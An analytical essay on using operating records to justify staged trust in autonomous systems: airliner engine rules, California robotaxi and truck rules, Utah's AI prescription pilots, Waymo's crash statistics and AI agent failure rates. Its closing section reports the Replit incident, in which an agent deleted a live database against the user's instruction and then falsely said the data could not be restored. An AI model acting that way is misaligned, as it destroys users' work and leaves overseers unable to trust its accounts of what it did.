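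The disagreement is smaller than it appears. Bishop and colleagues place their work in the same tradition of revising the safety case as evidence arrives from the road. They don't recommend simply accumulating miles until the statistics are good enough either, because their method requires substantial confidence in the system's safety before it drives on public roads.

Still, the two approaches can go wrong in different ways. The confidence horizon needs a defensible number for the prior, future trips that resemble past ones, and someone who would notice any mishap. If those conditions are met, the authority can use it to calculate exactly how much operation to allow. A positive trust balance doesn't need a number for the prior, and it can still be used after the first accident. But it depends on leading indicators that predict harm, and on a company that will slow down when they look bad.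 A company can easily claim to have such a safety culture, which is hard for a regulator to measure.

An authority could use both approaches, basing its prior on the kind of engineering evidence that Koopman and Wagner want and using the horizon to limit the size of each stage. Neither approach determines whether a 5% chance of a mishap is acceptable to pedestrians, so the authority has to judge that by comparing the risk with what the shuttle replaces.

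### Twin-engine airliners

The best precedent for expanding in stages is probably the rule on how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport. For decades, American rules generally kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at their speed on one engine. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration began to allow approved aircraft to fly up to 120 minutes away, and in 1988 it raised the limit to 180.

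Permission to go farther depends on how often engines shut down in flight. Under the current American standard, an aircraft that earns approval through service experience can have at most 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for 120-minute approval, 0.02 for 180-minute approval, and 0.01 for anything longer. The record must normally cover at least 250,000 engine hours across the world's fleet.

An engine type that just meets the 180-minute standard would shut down about five times in 250,000 hours, which gives regulators enough events for a rough estimate of its shutdown rate. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be about twice the observed rate, but the estimate becomes more precise as the fleet keeps flying.

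The danger is that the second engine also fails before the aircraft can land. If the engines fail independently, the chance of this during a three-hour diversion is about one in 17,000 with engines that just meet the 180-minute standard. With engines that just meet the looser 120-minute standard, it is one in 10,000 for a two-hour diversion and would be one in 6,700 for a three-hour one. The rule therefore requires more reliable engines before it allows longer diversions.

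The assumption that failures are independent is the weak point, as it is for software. In 1983 mechanics left the same oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and all three lost oil on one flight. The crew restarted one engine and landed in Miami. The rules for long flights over water by twin-engine jets now restrict doing the same kind of maintenance on both engines during one visit.

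The scheme worked because an engine shuts down for much the same reasons over Kansas as over the Atlantic, and over Kansas the pilot can land nearby. Airlines could therefore measure the shutdown rate where a failure did little harm before they took the larger risk of flying over the ocean. Developers of driving software don't have an indicator this good, because a near miss on a quiet street isn't obviously caused by the same faults as a fatal crash at a junction.

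### California's mileage requirements

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy commercially. Each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and the company must also prepare a safety case. Inside Global Tech notes that robotaxi companies must separately meet the state Public Utilities Commission's requirements, which the new rules don't change.

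For a car, the mileage is weak evidence of safety. By the zero-failure bound, 50,000 miles without a crash support only a claim that the crash rate is below one in 17,000 miles. On Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers have a reported crash about once in half a million miles. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 62% chance of completing the 50,000 miles without a crash. The DMV's announcement also gives no crash rate at which a company fails, so the mileage is only a minimum amount of experience, and the main evidence of safety has to come from the safety case.

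The truck requirement is ten times larger, but even a million crash-free miles over both phases would fall short of the 1.6 million needed to show that the trucks crash no more often than the average human driver. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that only 100,000 of the 500,000 miles must be driven in California, and CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* says that up to 400,000 may come from elsewhere. A company with a long record on Texan motorways would then have to argue that this record applies to Californian mountain passes.

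The confidence horizon gives a more favourable result for the early stages. Suppose, generously, that an assessor is 92% confident that a car has no dangerous fault. The 50,000 miles without a driver then support another 250,000. The earlier 50,000 don't count, because the safety driver could have prevented a mishap. A hundred robotaxis that each drove 150 miles a day would cover the 250,000 miles in 17 days. For trucks the horizon is 2.5 million miles, which 100 trucks would cover in about three months if each drove 100,000 miles a year.

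So the mathematics could support a small commercial launch but not rapid growth straight after it. The rules partly allow for growth in stages. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speed, or the weather in which its vehicles operate, when public safety requires it. Companies must also report mileage, system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles, which will give the department evidence for setting the limits. I think it would be better to set a fleet limit at launch and raise it as clean miles accumulate, because a limit imposed only after a problem can't reduce the number of vehicles that had it.

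California's self-driving trucks are still at the first stage. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August. A safety driver must stay behind the wheel, and the trucks can't test on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less unless they are on a direct route between destinations.

On 5 August, days before the state issued those permits, the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, asked the Alameda Superior Court to repeal the rules. The suit mostly concerns procedure. The union argues that the DMV avoided its duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks, and that it didn't properly weigh the risk to other road users. The second argument resembles Koopman's, though the court could decide the case without considering whether half a million miles is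 enough.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is using stages for a different kind of autonomous system. Doctronic, a health technology company, has an AI system that asks patients about their health and decides whether to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The state suspended some of its licensing rules so that the company could test the system.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets three stages of review for prescription renewals. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients overall before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal afterwards. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription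 Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes the first two stages in the same way. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, which is much more than the agreement requires.

If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the zero-failure bound would put the error rate below 1.2%, with 95% confidence. That would still allow up to 240 errors in 20,000 renewals. The bound also applies only to the whole mixture of patients. The system covers about 190 drugs, from vitamins to blood thinners, so 250 renewals average little more than one per drug. If ten of the patients took blood thinners, ten correct decisions would show only that the error rate for that group is below 26%. Reviewing 250 renewals in each category, as in Fortune's version, would have given the 1.2% limit for blood thinners too.

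Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in its first five months. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. If the remaining 3% were errors, that would be about eight in 250, and the upper limit on the error rate would be 5.7%, rather than the 1.2% for a record with no errors.

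The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, says that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents and that the reported disagreements carried at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. But a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the absence of injuries is partly due to the doctors. Those doctors work with Doctronic, though the state has since begun an independent review.

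The sizes of the first two stages are sensible. Under the assumptions that make *k* equal to 5, 250 patients without serious harm would support another 1,250, and the second stage has 1,000. If both stages passed without serious harm, their 1,250 patients would support another 6,250. The agreement does not limit the third stage's size, and Fortune reported a co-founder's estimate that tens of thousands of people could use the system in its first year. Doctors would also check at most a tenth of renewals, so many errors could go unnoticed and later patients would add less to the record than the first 1,250.

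The pilot has moved slowly and was still in its first stage after seven months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample in the second stage, but the agreement requires checks on all 1,000 patients. If the checks found no errors, the bound would put the error rate below 0.3% with 1,000 patients, but only below 3% with 100.

The system declined to renew 28% of requests, and doctors judged 31% of those decisions too cautious. A co-founder said that the company could tune the system to approve more. That might well help patients, but the tuned system would be a new version, and the earlier record of approvals would not cover the kinds of renewal it newly approved.

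Waiting also has drawbacks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that about 125,000 American deaths each year are linked to not taking medicines as prescribed. It also points out that pharmacists in most states can already issue some refills from dispensing history alone, so requiring a full medical record would hold the AI in Utah's pilot to a higher standard than some existing services. Those services are a fair benchmark, although the office admits that missing records matter most for long-term illnesses, which the pilot treats.

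Utah's second renewal pilot, with a company called Legion, covers only psychiatric medicines and has clearer tests. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement between the AI and doctors on the first 250 requests, and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The first stage therefore allows at most four disagreements, and a system whose decisions doctors would reject 3% of the time has about a 13% chance of passing it. That system would almost certainly fail the second stage, but by then doctors review each case only after the prescription has gone out.

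In October the state went further and approved an AI system that writes first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that this system also has three stages of physician review. It comes from a different company, Nolla Health, and choosing a treatment is a different task from continuing one, so Doctronic's record provides little evidence about it.

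### When to stop or go back

A staged scheme is a weak test if it can only expand. The Doctronic agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no level at which the pilot fails. The state can end the pilot at any time and for any reason. This is flexible, but an official who has publicly backed a pilot may find it easier to explain away a bad month than to cancel. The agreement also expires after 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, so the pilot can't continue indefinitely just because nobody reviews it.

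The authority can make stopping easier by choosing thresholds in advance, and these have to account for the number of trips. Suppose the town will accept one minor injury in 10,000 trips. It could pause the service after a first injury within 500 trips, a second within 3,600 or a third within 8,200. A shuttle that just meets the standard has about a 5% chance of reaching each threshold, and a more than 5% chance of triggering a pause overall because any of the three is enough. A shuttle ten times as dangerous would trigger a pause with about 99% probability, after three injuries at most. The town would presumably pause the service after a single death.

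A stop can be partial. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state made it, called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) kept it running, pointing out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. But in May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide and other heart-rhythm drugs from the list. It also wanted patients on certain blood thinners to see a doctor at about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. Clinical experts' concerns about particular drugs prompted these changes. Waiting for the statistics would have been a mistake, since 250 patients might not include anyone on flecainide.

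How far an authority can safely expand operation in one stage also depends on how quickly it can reverse the expansion. California's new rules require companies to direct their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. A software company could suspend a whole robotaxi fleet about as fast. AI prescribing is harder to reverse, because a patient may already have taken home 90 days of tablets by the time the AI is switched off.

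Restarting operation after a mishap is harder to get right than stopping it. The company will usually change the software and say that it has fixed the fault. Bishop and colleagues warn that such changes may not improve a machine-learning system, because its failure rate could rise and fall as engineers fix one fault and cause another. The safest course is to treat the repaired system as a new version and return it to an earlier stage. That gives the company a reason not to report mishaps, so the decision to return the system to an earlier stage shouldn't depend on the company's reports alone.

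## What the robotaxi record shows

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has expanded in stages since. Because it publishes both its mileage and its crashes, its record is the fullest public test of whether operational data can justify trust in an autonomous system. Waymo (2026) announced in September that its vehicles had prevented an estimated 841 injury crashes.

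Waymo's data page covers 271.3 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat through the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for its human benchmark, a reduction of 82%. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 at the benchmark rate. The count includes crashes in which anybody was injured, whoever caused the crash.

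Saying that robotaxis "prevented" 841 crashes slightly overstates the evidence, because it assumes that people would otherwise have driven the same miles. Some passengers would have taken a bus, and the cars also drive empty between passengers. There is probably still a benefit, because at these rates robotaxis could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before they caused a net increase in injury crashes. But the 841 figure comes from multiplying the difference between the human and robotaxi crash rates by a distance, and the human rate is an estimate.

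### How Waymo builds its benchmark

The human benchmark starts with police crash records and traffic volumes for the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles, and leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven few miles on them. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's record counts crashes per mile driven by its cars, so the human rate has to be calculated per vehicle too.

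Waymo then corrects the human crash rate for unreported crashes. According to a federal estimate, people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo multiplies the human rate by 1.47 (100/68). Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% rather than 82%.

The last adjustment is for where the cars drive. Suppose 90% of a city's driving is in suburbs with two injury crashes per million miles, and the other 10% is downtown, where there are eight. The city's average is 2.6. A robotaxi fleet that does half its driving downtown should have a benchmark of 5. If the company used the city average instead, a fleet as safe as local drivers would look almost twice as dangerous. Waymo divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the miles its cars drive there.

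Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day because the traffic data are annual averages. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in it. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but that seems to matter little. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, they had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

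### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. To account for crashes that people don't report, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) removes the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported, instead of raising the human count.

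Reviewers read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes. The test is subjective, but the answers agree fairly well with federal reports, which mentioned police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases and 16% of the "no" cases.

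Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Most of the human miles were in Phoenix and Los Angeles, while nearly a third of Waymo's were in San Francisco. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city still gives a reduction of 67%.

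The results varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate from 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so the result doesn't show whether Waymo was safer than human drivers there. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

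The San Francisco result is harder to explain, since Waymo had driven 16 million miles there. The human crash rate used for comparison is probably too low. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests inconsistent police reporting, and the study's numbers support this. Injury crashes make up 53% of police-reported crashes around San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix, as expected if many minor crashes around San Francisco go unrecorded. The human rate also covers the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. Recorded traffic in the region also jumped by 29% in 2024, possibly because of a data error. This increase lowers the human crash rate for the year in which Waymo drove most of its miles there.

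### Why the two studies differ

The two headline figures, 82% and 68%, measure different things. Waymo's is for injury crashes and IIHS's is for all crashes that people would report. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%. (Seven more Waymo crashes had injuries of unknown severity. Counting all of them as injury crashes, and none of the equivalent human ones, would still leave a reduction of 72%.)

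This close agreement is partly luck, because the underlying rates are quite different:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Robotaxis, Waymo | Human benchmark, Waymo | Robotaxis, IIHS | Human drivers, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.42 |
| All areas studied | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

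Waymo's rates for its own cars are higher because it counts any alleged injury, including ones that nobody would have reported to the police. Its rates for human drivers are higher partly because of the correction for unreported crashes. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, multiplying the IIHS figure by 1.47 gives almost exactly Waymo's benchmark. In San Francisco, the same calculation gives 1.87, while the benchmark is 6.71. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from comparing the cars with drivers on dense city streets rather than across the region.

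That adjustment is reasonable in principle, but it greatly affects the estimate of crashes avoided. San Francisco accounts for about 500 of the 841 crashes avoided. If the benchmark there were 1.87, the total would fall from 841 to about 440, and the overall reduction from 82% to 71%. The conclusion that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers therefore holds even with a very unfavourable benchmark, but the number of crashes avoided is much less certain.

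Both studies also rely on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage. IIHS judged the crashes independently but had no independent count of the miles. Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage about threefold to account for the difference IIHS found, which seems unlikely.

Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample, so there were fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared 167 driverless crashes with human ones. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but when the robotaxi had passengers, someone was injured in 44% of crashes. Empty cars thus explain about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injures someone. Having fewer people on the road to injure is a benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Airbag deployments are better evidence, since a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anybody is inside.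 Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent than the benchmark, with no correction for unreported crashes.

### Deaths

The American traffic death rate has been between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, three or four people would die in 271 million miles of human driving. This comparison is slightly unfair to a fleet because when two cars collide and one person dies, the national figure includes one death, but both cars have been in a fatal crash. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for the same reason. In the IIHS data, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 271 million miles would be in about six fatal crashes.

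At least two people died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars during those miles. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes the first crash, in San Francisco in January 2025. An empty Waymo had stopped at a red light when an SUV hit the line of waiting cars at high speed. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in Tempe, near Phoenix, and landed in the path of another car. The company's figures imply that only three crashes killed or seriously injured anybody, so at most one other crash was fatal, unless a police report was missing.

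The count should include the deaths even though Waymo's cars seem blameless in both cases, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit while waiting at a red light.

With two fatal crashes over this distance, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 0.24 to 7.2. Local drivers would be expected to have six, so Waymo's cars could be anywhere from 25 times less likely to be in a fatal crash to 20% more likely. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to test its death rate. The distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths.

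If we use the local rate and the same one-sided bound, two fatal crashes in about 285 million miles would be enough to show that the cars do better than human drivers. With three fatal crashes, it would take about 350 million miles. In August 2026, after the period covered by Waymo's release, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

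The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars have been in three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark, which implies a reduction of 85% to 99%. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are a good reason to expect fewer deaths, though the simulations depend on correctly predicting what other road users would have done.

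### School buses and other faults an average can miss

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, since children may be about to cross. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its vehicles because a software fault could make them slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it anyway. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo…*, reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on 17 November, before the recall.

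On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked in 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update. NHTSA hasn't concluded that the update failed. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, which is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

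The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its…* adds that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. The violations therefore added nothing to the company's injury rate. Even if one had injured a child, the total would have risen from 182 injury crashes to 183, and the reduction would still be 82%. Waymo's data page doesn't give the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, or the same figure for human drivers, who also pass buses illegally. An assessor needs both to find a fault like this.

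The benchmark covers only surface streets, so a good result against it is not evidence that the cars can handle freeways. Between 11 April and 18 May 2026, 13 Waymos reportedly entered closed freeway construction zones, according to the AI Incident Database. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes the recall that followed.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its vehicle, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The Waymo was undamaged, so the comparison would exclude this crash even if it had happened on a city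 street.

The incident fits a wider pattern. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Most were clearly the other driver's fault, and nearly all of the Waymos' own likely mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. Waymo's data show a 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only a 48% reduction in front-to-rear crashes, which now make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes. IIHS found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than human-driven vehicles, but it counted only 13 such crashes, so the true rates could be the same.

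### Is a lower average enough?

Philip Koopman and William Widen, a law professor, argue that a lower overall rate of harm doesn't by itself make a vehicle acceptably safe. First, the risk may shift to different people. A fleet could lower the overall rate by preventing many drunk drivers from hurting themselves, while putting pedestrians in more danger than before. Second, the vehicle may drive negligently. A person who drives past a stopped school bus can't excuse it by pointing to 20 years without a crash, and Koopman and Widen would hold a computer driver to a similar duty of care.

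Waymo's available data show no sign that the average improvement hides greater danger to any broad group of road users. The company reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than its benchmark, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. But the data don't separate out children getting off a school bus, who could be in greater danger even if pedestrians in general are much safer. The objection about negligence doesn't depend on the average.

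The usual reply is that regulators should judge a fleet by net lives saved. Banning a fleet that injures fewer people than human drivers do would lead to more injuries, and the additional victims matter just as much even though nobody can identify them in advance. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than by a single viral video.

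This reply is a strong argument against banning the whole fleet. Waymo's figures imply about three more injury crashes for every million miles driven by humans instead of its cars. The fleet averaged about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, so stopping it for a month could cause around 50 more injury crashes. Even if the true benefit were half as large, a shutdown would do a lot of harm in response to 25 school-bus violations, none of which involved a collision.

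A fleet's good average safety record is a much weaker reason to tolerate its failure to stop for school buses than to let it operate. The company can fix the software, or keep its cars away from streets where buses are unloading until it does, and still provide nearly all of the safety benefit. A regulator can therefore use the average to decide whether the fleet should operate and still require it to stop for school buses. A fault that nobody could fix or avoid would be a harder case. If a fleet saved 20 vehicle occupants a year but killed 10 more pedestrians, someone who counts only lives would approve it. Koopman and Widen's argument would count heavily against it, and more data wouldn't settle the disagreement.

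### Other companies' robotaxis

None of this shows how safe other companies' cars are. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, Zoox reported five injury crashes and May Mobility two, including crashes with a safety driver on board. Tesla reported none, but it redacts most of the details.

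Because mileage data were missing, Jang compared types of crash instead. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. These results are mostly about Waymo, which accounts for at least 79% of the driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024. Without Waymo the ratio is about seven, though from very few crashes, which suggests that other companies' cars also seldom run into the vehicle in front. But a car that brakes abruptly will also tend to get hit from behind, and a company whose cars had every type of crash ten times as often would have the same mix of crashes.

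Waymo's success shows that driverless taxis can operate in several large cities with few injuries. Another developer could reasonably cite this as evidence that it can achieve the same, but it would still need its own safety record unless its cars are very similar to Waymo's.

Apollo Go, the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxi service, may have enough experience for such a record. It announced in February 2026 that it had driven over 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government doesn't publish crash data. Understanding AI reports that in early April the service appeared to shut down suddenly in Wuhan, leaving robotaxis stopped across the city, some of them on freeways, and that several crashes seem to have followed. This looks like a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event makes many copies of a system fail together. Even a complete count of Apollo Go's earlier crashes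 might not have revealed this risk, because cars that have driven millions of miles separately can still all depend on the same service staying online.

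## What a record can show about AI agents

Robotaxis all do much the same job, so people can agree to measure their work in miles. AI agents do thousands of different jobs, so anyone who wants to know their failure rate must first choose what to count. An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text) that acts through software tools. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives examples of what these tools do, including running code, calling outside services and messaging other agents.

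An agent works in a loop. A person gives it a goal, and the model writes a request to use a tool. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. The loop continues until the model finishes or stops to ask a question, or the person interrupts.

### Actions, tasks and hours

The smallest unit of exposure is the action, a single use of a tool. Actions are easy to count, even for a developer that can't see what its customers have built. Anthropic counted them because it had no reliable way to group its customers' requests into longer pieces of work. But harm can result from a combination of actions. An agent may have good reason to open a list of customers and good reason to send an email, and still leak the list by doing one after the other.

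Counting tasks avoids this problem, and people also decide task by task what to hand over to an agent. The same agent can look much more dangerous per task than per action. If one action in a million does serious harm and a task takes 200 actions, about one task in 5,000 does serious harm. But tasks vary widely in size, from correcting a typo to work that would take a person several days.

Operating hours are a suitable measure for cars and aircraft engines, which run at a fairly steady pace, but not for agents. In early 2026 Anthropic released a mode in which one of its models produced output 2.5 times as fast. An agent in that mode could do up to 2.5 times as much harm per hour, even if its decisions were no worse. People can also run several agents at once, so one hour of a user's time may include many hours of agent work.

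Tasks are probably the best unit for an overall rate, as long as the developer reports short and long ones separately. Suppose an agent completes a million tasks without serious harm. The zero-failure bound then gives us 95% confidence that it does serious harm in no more than about 3 tasks per million. At ten million tasks a day, that would still allow up to about 30 seriously harmful ones daily. That volume is plausible, since OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users of the company's Codex agent in June.

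At that pace the bound also falls quickly. Thirty million clean tasks, or three days of use, would lower the limit to one harmful task a day. Agents therefore don't have the robotaxis' shortage of exposure, but it is much harder to know whether each task really was harmless. If reviewers notice only a fraction *s* of harmful tasks, then *n* tasks in which they noticed no harm support only

p ≤ 3/(sn)

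A robotaxi crash is hard to miss, but an agent's error in a payroll program could go unnoticed for months. If people notice only one in ten harmful tasks, a record of a million apparently clean tasks is consistent with 30 harmful ones per million, or 300 a day at 10 million tasks a day.

### How people use agents

The most detailed measurements in Anthropic's study come from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, because Anthropic can follow whole sessions there. It timed how long the agent worked before it stopped, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, though it has declined somewhat since. The rise was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that people were becoming more willing to leave the agent alone.

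Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of the evidence is that between August and December, interventions by its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and a higher success rate doesn't show that the remaining failures were harmless.

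By default, Claude Code makes the user approve every action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned this off in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may well be right, although Anthropic accepts that experienced users could simply be attempting harder work.

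Interruptions have the same weakness as disengagements in driving, because the log doesn't contain the dangers nobody noticed. Interruptions also happen for many reasons. About 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic examined a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated how risky the actions were but didn't count how many did harm. Even if none of the roughly 8,000 irreversible actions had done harm, the zero-failure bound for them would be about one in 2,700.

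People were also involved in a smaller share of actions on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%), though they were probably needed more on the complex ones. Both figures may be too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

Even when a person has approved an agent's action, they may not have checked it carefully. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its settings suggest. It proposes recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject the agent's proposals. It also proposes testing reviewers with deliberately wrong proposals, blocking those actions before they can have any effect. Without such data, nobody can tell how much of an agent's clean record is due to the people checking it.

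Later data from OpenAI show people giving agents larger tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that over 10% of users run three or more agents simultaneously at least once a week. The share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) puts that share at 25.6%. These figures are rough because a model estimated each task's length and the sample was 0.1% of the individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their queries.

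Businesses that build their own agents seem to be more cautious. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarises a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Some businesses have also become less trusting. In surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents, reported by Plumb (2026) in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, the share that let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. A fall that large in one month may partly reflect who answered, and the surveys measure how much organisations trust agents, not how trustworthy the agents are.

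Outsiders often can't check what an agent did. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 deployed agents and found that 10 give users a detailed trace of their actions and visible reasoning. Only 20 document a way to pause or stop the agent, and on some business platforms the only option is to stop every agent at once.

### A deleted database and four intrusions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. Lemkin had told the agent not to make further changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent then reported that the data couldn't be restored, which was false. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the databases agents use during development from live ones.

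One deletion hardly changes the failure rate of a product that handles many tasks, but this one showed that the agent had a permission it shouldn't have had. It also showed that investigators can't rely on the agent's own account of what happened, so the log has to come from the software that carries out the agent's requests. Others learned of the deletion because Lemkin wrote about it publicly. Databases of AI incidents depend heavily on such accounts and don't count the tasks that went well.

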